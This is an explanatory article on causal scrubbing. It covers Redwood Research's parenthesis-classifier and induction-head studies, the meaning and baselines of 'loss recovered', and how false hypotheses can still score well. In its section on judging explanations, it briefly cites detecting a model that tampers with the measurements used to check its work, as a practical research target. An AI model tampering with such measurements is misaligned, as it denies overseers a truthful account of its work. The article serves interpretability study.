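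The flaw that had already hurt 3a explains this result. Some strings pass the depth check at a position but still carry a signal of imbalance there, which the hypothesis doesn't mention. In 3a, drawing such a string brings in the whole signal. In 3c, the algorithm may take one term from such a string, but the other terms usually come from strings without the signal, which dilutes it.

Suppose that 2% of the permitted strings carry the signal, that it adds 1 to each of four terms, and that head 2.1 reports a failure once the total reaches 3. If all four terms come from one string, the total is 4 at 2% of positions, and a run with 40 positions goes wrong 55% of the time. If each term comes from its own string, at least three of the four strings would have to carry the signal. This happens at about 3 positions in 100,000, or in one run out of 800. The average total is 0.08 in both cases, but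 it varies much less with separate draws, and head 2.1 responds to the extremes. (The real gain was much smaller, as one would expect if the signal is not spread so evenly.)

Redwood Research described the general problem in terms of variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For two terms R and S,

Var(R + S) = Var(R) + Var(S) + 2 Cov(R, S)

The covariance, Cov(R, S), is positive if R and S tend to rise and fall together and negative if they tend to offset each other. Drawing R and S separately removes this covariance. In the earlier example, where R was x3 and S was −x3, the covariance was negative, so separate draws did harm. In the parenthesis classifier, the terms seem to reinforce each other, so separate draws make the total less variable. If the lost variation was harming the network, a hypothesis that ignores the correlation looks more accurate than it is.

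Drawing separate strings for different positions also affected the score. When the team ran 3d with the second attention layer's output taken from the same string at every position, the score fell. If the team had run only this version, it could not have separated the effect of splitting the total into parts from the effect of sharing a string across positions. In the rest of the study, the choice between separate and shared strings made very little difference.

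Chan and colleagues concluded that the gains in 3c and 3d were not legitimate. A hypothesis that permits drawing the terms separately also permits drawing them all from one string, and if the hypothesis is right, performance should hold either way. Drawing all the terms from one string reproduces experiment 3a, which scores 77%. As a remedy, the team suggested adding an adversary who could demand such joint draws.

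Experiments 3b and 3c both recovered 84%, with losses of 0.68 and 0.69. The gain in 3b came from a better description of what head 0.0 computes, while the gain in 3c came from diluting a signal that the description had missed. The team built its combined hypothesis on 3b, so the final 72% does not include the gain from dilution.

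## What did the test show about induction heads?

In its second study, Redwood Research tested other researchers' published explanation of induction heads, using ordinary text instead of artificial strings. This standard account recovered only 35% of the loss in a small language model. The team then revised the hypothesis five times and reached 89%, but the final version was much messier than the original.

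### Queries, keys and values

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position in a text. The dot product of the current position's query and another position's key gives a score for that pair of positions. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a matrix.

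Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the only two positions have the keys (2, 1) and (0, 3). The scores are 2 and 0, so softmax gives the first position 88% of the weight, and most of the output comes from that position's value. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and the head copies the values from there.

The team illustrates the standard account with a passage that introduces Mr. Dursley and, a few sentences later, breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so it should predict "ley" next. According to the standard account, it does so in three steps:

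1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the position after it. The first "ley" now carries a record that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer forms a query from the token "urs". This query matches the key at the first "ley", which contains the record of "urs".
3. The induction head copies the value at the first "ley", which comes from that token itself, and so raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

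The mechanism needs two layers because the second head uses what the first one wrote. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that single-layer models do not develop induction heads.

### The model and the text

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It added positional information to the queries and keys but not to the values. The team used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head. Head 0.0 did not fit its label perfectly. On the token "to", for instance, it sometimes attended to the current position.

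The text came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in sequences of 300 tokens. Induction is useless after many tokens, so the team made a whitelist of tokens after which it tends to help. For each token A, it compared two simple ways of predicting whether B comes next. One uses only how often B follows A in the whole collection. The other also counts the earlier occurrences of A in the same text, *m* of them followed by B and *n* followed by something else:

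log-odds of B = log P(B | A) − log P(not B | A) + β(m − n)

The constant β sets how much each earlier occurrence counts. Suppose β is 2 and B generally follows A 1% of the time. If A has already occurred three times in the text, followed by B each time, the predicted probability of B rises from 1% to 80%. If B followed A only two of the three times, it rises to 7%. The team put A on the whitelist if the second method had a lower average loss by at least a small margin.

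This filter considers only the last token of the prompt. A text that ends in a whitelisted token stays in the data even if induction would give the wrong answer, and the loss always depends on the actual next token. The team wanted the hypothesis to cover when the model relies on induction as well as how. They expected other ways of choosing the tokens to give similar results, but the hypotheses recovered less of the loss when they scored all tokens instead of only the whitelisted ones. This fits the team's suspicion that the two heads also do other things.

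On the whitelisted data, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the team ran heads 1.5 and 1.6 on an unrelated text and everything else on the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. The percentages in this study measure how much of that 0.053 increase is recovered, so they describe only what the two induction heads contribute. A score of 0% means a loss of 0.213, not the shuffled-label baseline used in the parenthesis study, and a score of 35% means a loss of about 0.194.

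### The standard account scores 35%

The team split the standard account, which it called the naive hypothesis, into three claims and tested each on its own before combining them.

Under the hypothesis, queries depend only on the current token. Normally the query at the second "urs" is computed from the vector for "urs" and the outputs of all eight first-layer heads at that position. In the scrubbed run, the token vector still came from the real text, but the eight outputs came from an unrelated text. This recovered only 51%. The same test for values, which supposedly depend only on the token being copied, recovered 90%.

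Under the narrower claim about keys, only what head 0.0 copies from the previous position should matter. The team therefore took the head's attention pattern from the unrelated text and used the real text only for the value at the previous position. This swap should do no harm if the head always attends one token back, whatever the text. The test recovered 79%.

The table shows these results and those of the five later versions. For each of the first three columns, the team scrubbed one kind of vector and left the other two intact.

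| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Refinement 1 | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Refinement 2 | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Refinement 3 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Refinement 4 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Refinement 5 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

Every joint score is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of its three component scores. For the naive hypothesis, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. If the losses had added up instead, the hypothesis would have lost 49 + 21 + 10 = 80 points and recovered 20%. We would expect the scores to multiply if the head helps only when all three vectors are good enough and each scrub independently spoils a share of the examples. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from the naive hypothesis, because the two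 calculations give similar results when the scores are near 100%. For refinement 4, adding the losses gives 85% and multiplying the scores gives 86%.

The queries are a more promising place to look for the missing information than the values, because perfect queries would have nearly doubled the naive hypothesis's joint score, while perfect values would have multiplied it by only 1.1.

The low score was roughly what some of the people behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had guessed when the team described the experiment to them before running it.

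### Five refinements

Many attention heads give part of their attention to the current position, so a first-layer head's output at "urs" usually contains a transformed copy of "urs". The induction heads were trained alongside these heads and probably use the copies as well as the original token vector. Refinement 1 therefore lets the copies through to the queries and values. For the keys, it lets through what all eight first-layer heads bring from the previous position, instead of only what head 0.0 brings.

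The attention weights still come from the unrelated text. If a first-layer head gives 60% of its attention to the current position in that text, the query receives the copy of "urs" at 60% strength, regardless of the weight the head would have given it on the real text. The hypothesis is that the induction heads depend on the typical behaviour of the first-layer heads rather than on how their attention varies with the text. The joint score rose to 62%.

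Refinement 2 lets queries and keys use the current position and the two before it. The team expected this to help because an induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens match instead of one, as "D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley passage. They also thought the head might prefer to copy some tokens over others, which requires the key to carry information about the token at its own position. The joint score rose to 76%. Of the sets of positions the team tried, these three were the smallest that captured nearly all the benefit.

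Some of the remaining damage came from heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. If a text contains "Democratic" three times, such a head may spread its attention over all three. Its output is the same as if it had attended only to the current copy, because values in the first layer depend only on the token. If *v* is the value for "Democratic", then *v*/3 + *v*/3 + *v*/3 is *v*. But the attention pattern from an unrelated text doesn't line up with the positions of the copies. It may give the current token a weight of only 0.3, and the head then outputs 0.3*v* plus a mixture of other tokens' values.

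Refinement 3 avoids the problem by no longer scrubbing these three heads, or head 0.0, when they feed the queries and keys. This gave the best joint score, 91%. But four of the eight first-layer heads now run as usual on the real text, and the hypothesis includes no claim about them except that they matter. The team was happy with the score but not with how little the hypothesis specified.

For refinement 4, the team went back to refinement 2 and changed only the queries. It split the output of each of the three copy-seeking heads into an estimate and an error, as it had with head 0.0 of the parenthesis classifier. Only the estimate came from the real text. It is what the head would produce if it attended only to the current token. This tests the claim that the heads' varying attention patterns make no important difference to the queries. The query score was 97%, one point below refinement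 3, where the heads ran unmodified.

The joint score was 86%, five points lower than for refinement 3. Nearly all of the drop comes from the keys, whose score fell from 97% to 91% because the team was again scrubbing head 0.0 and the other first-layer heads that feed them. Despite the lower score, the team now had a specific and well-supported description of three heads that refinement 3 had left unexplained.

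Refinement 5 deals with the exceptions in head 0.0's behaviour. When the apostrophe in "I've" takes up two tokens, for example, the head skips it and attends from "ve" to "I". The team wrote a rule that calls a position atypical in any of three cases:

- the previous token is part of certain quotation marks or apostrophes;
- the previous token is "a" or "an";
- the current token is a full stop or "to".

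The algorithm could then take head 0.0's attention at a position only from a text where that position had the same status, typical or atypical. This restriction raised the key score from 91% to 94% and the joint score to 89%.

The team admitted that the rule is crude. It lets the head's attention after "a", where it tends to attend two tokens back, replace its attention on a full stop, where it behaves differently. Refinement 5 permits fewer swaps than refinement 4, but that alone doesn't explain the higher score. If the team had labelled positions typical or atypical at random, the rule would have ruled out as many swaps, but the remaining ones would have been as badly matched as before. The three extra points are therefore some evidence that the two categories capture a real difference.

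Two refinements scored well, so the two write-ups give different headline figures. Redwood Research's main post stops at refinement 4 and gives 86%. The detailed write-up adds refinement 5 as a bonus in an appendix and gives 89% in its introduction.

### Which paths, and what travels along them

The team did not write out formal hypotheses. In effect, the graph I was a copy of G without the connections the team considered unimportant, and each node of I passed on its whole input. Paths that mattered always received the real text, so the team swapped inputs that share a feature only in refinement 5. The scores mostly show which routes the information takes.

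Restricting the routes limits the information somewhat. In a comment on the main post, Neel Nanda suggested that a researcher should be able to replace the previous-token head's output with its output on any other text that has the same token in that position. This swap would change nothing for the naive hypothesis, because the head's attention pattern already comes from an unrelated text and the value at the previous position depends only on the token there. But it would have tested refinement 3, which leaves the head's attention pattern intact.

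None of the six versions tests which properties of a token matter. The key at the first "ley" may record exactly which token came before it, or only that that token was a fragment of a surname. To find out, a researcher would have to group tokens into classes and swap within them, as the parenthesis study did with its strings. Refinement 4's 86% score is therefore compatible with several accounts of what the induction heads compare.

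Using a single unrelated text per example also means that text's own patterns can interfere. In the test of the naive hypothesis, part of the query and part of each key came from the unrelated text. If that text repeated a phrase, these parts could match each other and draw the head's attention to a position that is irrelevant in the real text. Taking the queries and keys from two different texts would remove such matches except by chance. This might raise or lower the score, and in the parenthesis study a similar choice changed the score by several points.

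### More than a two-head circuit

Shlegeris later wrote, in a comment on Redwood Research's post, that the results showed induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. *some common confusion about induction heads* argues more cautiously that the standard account is probably still the best short description. Its author had spent six months doing interpretability research at Redwood. If a researcher could keep only one path each for the queries, keys and values, the essay argues, the three in the standard account would probably recover the most loss. It leaves open whether the account is mostly true but missing details, or describes only a small part of what the heads do.

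The test also separates two meanings of "induction head". The first is the two-head mechanism that researchers worked out in small models. The second is any head that attends to the right token and promotes it when a random sequence repeats. Researchers usually identify induction heads in large models by this behaviour, which reveals little about how the heads work. Since the two-head mechanism was an incomplete explanation in a two-layer model, it is unlikely to be a complete one in a model with dozens of layers.

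Later studies looked directly for the additional sources of information, and much of what they found fits the refinements. One example is the benefit of using three positions. Counting back from the first "ley", these hold "ley", "urs" and "D", so the key can record the two tokens before "ley", and the query can match both. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a two-layer transformer can do this. Several first-layer heads copy tokens from different distances back, and one second-layer head compares the recent tokens with those before each candidate. A candidate's weight grows exponentially with the number of matching tokens. If each match adds 2 to the attention score, a candidate with two matches gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, one with a single match gets about 7, and one with none gets 1. When the researchers trained models on artificial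 sequences, the models developed the predicted attention patterns.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found the same tendency in Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, as it read novels. On average, a position that follows a one-token match received 1.71 times as much attention as other positions at the same distance. The ratio was 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more. The second matching token thus increased attention much more than any further ones did, which agrees with the team's finding that three positions were nearly enough.

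Match length is not the only factor, though. Oskin also studied 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word, and compared them with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching run of tokens before it. When the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the occurrence the heads chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text. For example, the heads completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin measured attention without removing any heads, so these results show where the heads attend but not why.

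In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied texts in which the same token has different successors in different contexts. For example, if a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a model has to predict which name follows the next "San". Some induction heads in the Qwen2.5 models attended to the right successor, while others, in earlier layers, attended about equally to both. The researchers then removed a head that looks one token back, in the layer just before one of the induction heads that favored the right successor. That induction head still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right context. If the standard account were complete, it should have lost the ability to find successors at all. The previous-token head was evidently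 supplying wider context, and other parts of the model could supply the identity of the previous token. In Redwood Research's model, too, keys improved when more than one first-layer head could contribute to them.

Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B favour the most recent successor and others the first.

Evidence from a larger model also supports the team's guess that keys carry information about the token to be copied. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Their prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends on a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When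 the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys in those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they found that two separate matches influenced the same attention score, the textbook one between "Mary" and "the token after Mary" and another between features for the names of aunts and uncles.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A hidden position has no visible token from which to form a query, and the paper finds that a first-layer head that reads the neighbouring token helps build the query as well as the key. In ordinary language models, according to the paper, the visible token can build the query by itself. Redwood Research's score of 51% suggests that the difference is smaller than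 the paper describes, since in its model the visible token alone failed to capture about half of what the queries contributed.

Values were the easy part of Redwood Research's study, at 97% from refinement 1 onwards. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a parallel case, a head that matches rhymes instead of identical tokens. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because both lines end in an "ee" sound. It then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so it differs from one only in its queries and keys.

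*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes a second kind of induction head in Llama-2-7b, which copies whole words. If "windowpane" is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", an ordinary induction head attends to "window", the next token to be copied, but a head of the second kind attends to "ane". The vector for "ane" alone does not identify the word, so the head can copy "windowpane" from that position only if the value there already combines information from all three tokens. The standard account of values leaves out this combined information.

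## What does a percentage of recovered loss mean?

Redwood Research's final hypotheses recovered 72% of the loss for the parenthesis classifier and 89% for the induction heads. The two percentages are on different scales because the team chose a different baseline for 0% each time, so they don't show that the team understood the induction heads better.

### Where zero lies

The parenthesis scale runs from a loss of 4.30, with shuffled labels, to 0.0003 for the intact network. The scale in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* runs only from 0.213, with the two induction heads resampled, to 0.160. An extra loss of 0.01 lowers a hypothesis's recovered loss by 0.2 percentage points on the first scale and 19 on the second.

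If the induction study had also used shuffled labels as its baseline, and the baseline loss had been 5, the standard account of induction, with its scrubbed loss of about 0.194, would have recovered 99.3% instead of 35%. But the claim that the induction heads do nothing useful would have recovered 98.9%, because the rest of the model predicts most of the text well without them. The study's narrower baseline gives no credit for those predictions.

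Similarly, in the parenthesis study, the claim about head 0.0 scored 88%. The score was 84% with that head's output randomised and 93% without the claim. On a scale from 84% to 93%, the claim would recover only about 40%.

The choice of baseline affects whether a hypothesis looks nearly complete or barely better than no explanation, but it never changes the ranking of hypotheses about the same network and dataset, because a lower loss always gives a higher score.

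### A constant guess scores 87%

The team used shuffled labels as its baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. It noted that this baseline has a higher loss than a well-calibrated guess made without any information, but didn't give that guess's loss.

The calculation is short. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so the best constant guess gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced. Its average loss is

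−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

and its score on the parenthesis scale is

(0.573 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30) = 87%

That is 15 points more than the combined hypothesis, although the guess ignores the string altogether.

The guess does well because the baseline loss is so high. The network is extremely confident, and shuffling the labels makes it wrong on about 38% of strings. For the average loss to reach 4.30, the loss on each wrong answer has to be about 11.2, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of around 1 in 70,000. The table compares four ways of answering without any information about the string being scored, assuming that every confident error has a loss of 11.2.

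| Answer | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Always "balanced", with the network's usual confidence | 8.27 | −92% |
| The network's answers to other strings | 4.30 | 0% |
| Always "unbalanced", with the network's usual confidence | 2.91 | 32% |
| A 26% chance of "balanced" every time | 0.573 | 87% |

These scores differ by up to 179 points, although none of the answers depends on the string. Much of what the percentage measures here is the loss that the errors add, not how much the explanation captures.

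With the constant guess as the baseline, the team's results look quite different:

| Hypothesis | Loss | 0% = shuffled labels | 0% = constant guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: equal-count check | 0.52 | 88% | 9% | 88% |
| 1b: count-and-start check | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| 3b: depth check by position, adjusted | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 88% |
| 4: combined | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 82% |

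The team later acknowledged in a comment that it should probably have included the constant guess in its results, but still considered its explanation meaningful. It argued that resampling preserves the variation in the activations and that the network is very confident. A scrubbed network therefore tends to make its mistakes confidently, which produces a high loss. If each error adds a loss of 11.2, even an otherwise perfect network does worse than the constant guess once it misclassifies about 5% of strings.

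The team also expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess after a simple correction to its confidence. The correction would multiply the network's output by one number and add another, with both numbers fitted to minimise the loss. A rough calculation supports part of this. The scrubbed network still classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. If someone took only the network's answers and gave each an 82% chance of being right, the loss would be

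−(0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.18) = 0.47

This loss is lower than 0.573, so the scrubbed network retains information about the string. But it covers only 18% of the gap in loss between the constant guess and the intact network. A fitted correction might do better, because it could also use the network's confidence in each answer.

Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, was not persuaded. Lin did not object in principle to evaluating models in ways that make them perform worse than a constant guess, but thought the team couldn't expect anyone else to care about such numbers without very extensive justification. This is a fair objection to using the 72% as a headline figure. Correcting the confidence afterwards also means testing a slightly different network, and the researcher has to decide how to fit the correction.

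Accuracy is less sensitive to confidence than loss is, and using it reverses the order of the combined hypothesis and the constant guess. If the 61% accuracy with shuffled labels counts as no recovery and the intact network's 100% as full recovery, the combined hypothesis recovers about 54% and the constant guess about 33%. One member of the team called the choice of metric an important degree of freedom, and suspected overfitting whenever an explanation does well on one metric and badly on all the others.

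### Scores above 100% and below zero

The score exceeds 100% whenever scrubbing lowers the loss, so it is not a share of a whole, even though it is written as a percentage. Scrubbing can lower the loss if the hypothesis leaves out a component that was making the predictions worse. If a scrub in the induction study had reduced the loss from 0.160 to 0.150, the score would have been 119%, and a loss of zero would have given a score of about 400%. In the parenthesis study, the intact model's loss is already so close to zero that no hypothesis could score more than about 100.01%.

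A score is negative when the scrubbed network does worse than the baseline. This is unlikely when the baseline is as bad as shuffled labels, and more likely when it is a sensible alternative. In the induction study, Li and Janson's least damaging constant would be such an alternative, similar to the constant guess. If it did 17.7% as much damage as resampling, as it did for their median component, the standard account's score would fall from 35% to about −270%, and the final hypothesis's from 89% to 38%. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for the two induction heads.

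The team did warn readers that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and meant it as an aid for comparing losses.

### Judging an explanation by its uses

A few months after the posts appeared, Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's main post that the biggest regret about the research was believing that the numbers were easy to interpret. Shlegeris no longer knew whether a middling result meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right but missing various minor factors.

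Shlegeris would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation with a score like 95% was basically correct. But the meaning of even that score depends on the scale. In the parenthesis study, 95% corresponds to a loss of 0.215, which is only 62% of the way from the loss of a constant guess to that of the intact network. Shlegeris found it plausible that explanations with lower scores were good enough for making AI systems safe, but also plausible that they were too incomplete to be of any use for that.

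A low score may also reflect how strict the test is. Neel Nanda, commenting on the same post, liked the method but worried that it was too strict about what counts as a genuine circuit. In the position-by-position depth check, for example, one bad replacement out of 40 could spoil a run.

Shlegeris proposed using the score only as a target while searching for explanations, and then judging the results by what people can do with them. For example, researchers could test whether an explanation helps someone construct adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model fail) or tell which of several mechanisms the model is using. Developers already do something similar with language models, which they train to predict web text but judge largely by whether they produce plausible completions.

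For the parenthesis classifier, a researcher could use the explanation to write strings that the network should misclassify, then compare its error rate on them with its error rate on strings written without the explanation. The team thought that a more exact, position-by-position account of head 0.0's attention might help predict such strings, though it would be harder to read. The natural zero for a test like this is how well people do without the explanation.

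In a later review, Shlegeris still called the metric by far the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But Shlegeris had come to doubt that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, and so no longer thought that measuring faithfulness mattered much. Shlegeris recommended that people who work with model internals test their techniques on practical tasks, such as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, or detecting when a model tampers with the measurements people use to check its work.

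Practical success is weaker evidence about the explanation itself. A person can sometimes make a classifier generalise better by ablating features that look irrelevant to its task, without understanding most of the network. An explanation that is right about the main mechanism may also be no help in finding failures caused by a detail it omits. Whether an explanation is useful also depends on which task the researcher chooses.

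### Comparing a score with chance

The essay *Interpretability As A Science* discusses loss recovered and argues that a single number is hard to interpret until researchers know what values it usually takes. It recommends permutation tests, in which a researcher computes the same score for many alternative hypotheses and looks at where the proposed one falls among them.

For example, two of the 24 orders of addition in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, including the true one, had zero error. An order picked at random would therefore match the best score about 8% of the time. The result would not be significant at the usual 5% level, even though the hypothesis is exactly right, because there are too few alternatives to compare it with.

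In the parenthesis study, the team could have randomly divided the strings into "pass" and "fail" groups of the same sizes as in experiment 1b, rerun the experiment with many such divisions, and compared the scores with 93%. That 93% would be much less impressive if random divisions typically scored 80% than if they scored 20%. The team's control for head 0.0 was a single comparison of roughly this kind. The induction study could likewise test the three points gained by refinement 5 against many random assignments of positions to categories.

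The result depends on the alternatives. In the essay's example, apples may be high in vitamin C compared with all other foods but not compared with other fruits. For a network, the alternatives could be other functions that the same component might compute or other components that might compute the same function, and these comparisons answer different questions. Random divisions of the strings are easy to beat. Even the equal-count check, the wrong feature that scored 88%, would almost certainly have passed such a test. Comparing a proposed feature with other plausible features would be a harder test, but the researcher would have to think of them first.

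Sampling error is a separate problem, and an easier one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats scores from intervention experiments as estimates of an average over all the inputs and interventions the researcher might have drawn. If each run gives a result between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence the average over *n* runs is within

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the true value. For the parenthesis study's 2,000 runs, this is about 0.03. The combined hypothesis's accuracy of 82% therefore has a margin of three points either way, which keeps it well above the 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

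That margin is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a wider margin. Asiaee's simplest method for this case gives a margin of about seven points after 2,000 runs. A more elaborate method needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments.

The formula doesn't apply directly to the loss, which has no upper limit, but the team's standard errors of 0.03 to 0.07 give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Two standard errors are at most 0.14, which is about three percentage points on the shuffled-label scale and about 24 on the constant-guess scale. Experiment 1a's loss of 0.52 is less than two standard errors below the constant guess's loss of 0.573, so a hypothesis that scored 88% was not clearly better than a constant guess.

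Researchers also revise their hypotheses after seeing the scores, as the team did five times in the induction study. If they try several versions on the same data and keep the best, its score will tend to be somewhat too high. Asiaee includes corrections for such multiple comparisons. Researchers can also avoid the problem by scoring the final version on new data.

None of these corrections helps to choose the metric or the swaps, which Asiaee's method takes as given. One of Asiaee's examples swaps each internal variable with a fixed probability, and raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the test much more severe. Asiaee treats the two results as answers to different questions, however precise each one is.

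## Can a false hypothesis score as well as a true one?

A correct but vague hypothesis passes because none of its swaps changes the network's output. Some false hypotheses also pass, even though their swaps change the output on many inputs, because causal scrubbing compares only average losses. Swaps that lower the loss can therefore offset swaps that raise it.

### Gains that cancel losses

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a small example. The inputs are the four pairs of bits, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are equally common. The correct label is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit and ignores the second, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the model's average loss is 0.5.

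Suppose a researcher claims that the model returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis, 00 and 10 are interchangeable, and so are 01 and 11. If the reference input is 00, the algorithm runs the model on 00 half the time and on 10 the other half, so the model is equally likely to output 0 or 1. The same is true for every other reference input.

| Reference | Label | Model's answer | Intact loss | Average scrubbed loss |
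|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model gets worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so its average loss doesn't change. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation and count the result as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly speaking, the percentage is undefined, because this model does no better than chance and so has no performance to explain. Random labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.

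The other example doesn't have this problem. Each input consists of three digits and a last element that is either 1 or −1, and the label is their sum, so the label of (4, 9, 6, −1) is 18. The model adds up all four numbers and then adds another 2, so its output is always 2 too high. According to the false hypothesis, the last element doesn't matter.

If the reference ends in 1 and its replacement in −1, the model's total drops by 2, which happens to correct the error. If the reference ends in −1 and its replacement in 1, the error grows to 4. Each of these happens in a quarter of runs. In the remaining half, the last element stays the same and so does the error:

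0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

Random labels give a loss of 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers exactly 100%. The exact match depends on the example's numbers and loss function. If the model were off by 1 instead of 2, the loss would rise from 1 to 1.5. With squared errors, the loss would rise from 4 to 6, but random labels would give 55.5, so the hypothesis would still recover 96%.

Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve a perfect answer. If the model had added correctly, the same hypothesis would have raised its loss from 0 to 1. Since these losses can't fall below zero, the gains can't average more than the intact model's loss. So almost no cancellation is possible in the parenthesis classifier, but plenty is possible in the induction study.

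Something similar happens in a real language model, though in a milder test than causal scrubbing. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-examined Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for GPT-2 small. The model chooses the wrong name on about 0.9% of the test sentences. With everything outside the circuit set to its mean, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Only two names are possible, so whenever the circuit disagrees with a wrong answer, it gives the right one. The circuit therefore corrects the model on about 0.75% of all sentences and introduces errors on about 0.5%. These mostly cancel out when accuracy is calculated, so the circuit scores about 99.4% and the model about 99.1%, a difference much smaller than their rate of disagreement.

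### Smuggling in the answer

Redwood Research constructed a case in which a false hypothesis makes a model look much better than it is. The model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model has no idea how to compute. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Half of the games are easy and half are hard, and the model can see which kind it is playing:

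| Game | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A random guess is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points in an easy game and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 in a hard one. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy games and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy games and the correct answer in hard ones. Both graphs have just one node after the input, so the algorithm replaces each input with another on which I gives the same answer. If the reference is a hard game whose correct answer is 1, the replacement may be another hard game whose correct answer is 1 or an easy game in which the model guesses 1. Assuming the model guesses 0 and 1 equally often, both kinds of replacement are equally likely:

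| Reference | Replacement | Model's output | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy, with the same guess | The guess | 0.5 |
| Easy | Hard, where that guess would be correct | "I don't know" | 0 |
| Hard | Easy, where the model guesses the correct answer | The correct answer | 10 |
| Hard | Hard, with the same correct answer | "I don't know" | 0 |

Each row accounts for a quarter of the runs, so the scrubbed model averages (0.5 + 0 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 2.625 points, more than ten times the real model's average. Scrubbing lowers the average score from 0.5 to 0.25 in easy games but raises it from 0 to 5 in hard ones.

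The extra points come from I, which can compute hashes even though the model can't. By choosing an easy game in which the model happens to guess 1, the algorithm passes the answer to a model that would otherwise have declined to guess. Computing the hash might not even be necessary, since every item in the dataset includes its label.

Any reader would notice a score ten times too high, but in a larger network the extra 2.375 points could offset an equal loss elsewhere and make the total look right. A person writing a hypothesis in good faith is unlikely to do this by accident, but a program that searches for high-scoring hypotheses might well do it because it raises the score.

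### Drawing noise in pieces

A researcher can also use noise to improve the average. In the earlier example of a neuron that serves two purposes, the researcher separated the useful terms from an interference term, 2cduw, and drew the interference from a random input. This is a fair test if the interference is noise. If another part of the network were correcting for it, the swap would separate the interference from its correction and the loss would rise.

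Redwood Research points out that the researcher may also write the interference as two equal halves, cduw + cduw. The outputs are the same, so the rewrite is legal, but the halves can now come from different inputs. If N is the whole term and N₁ and N₂ are its values on two independent inputs, the variance is

Var(N₁/2 + N₂/2) = Var(N)/4 + Var(N)/4 = Var(N)/2

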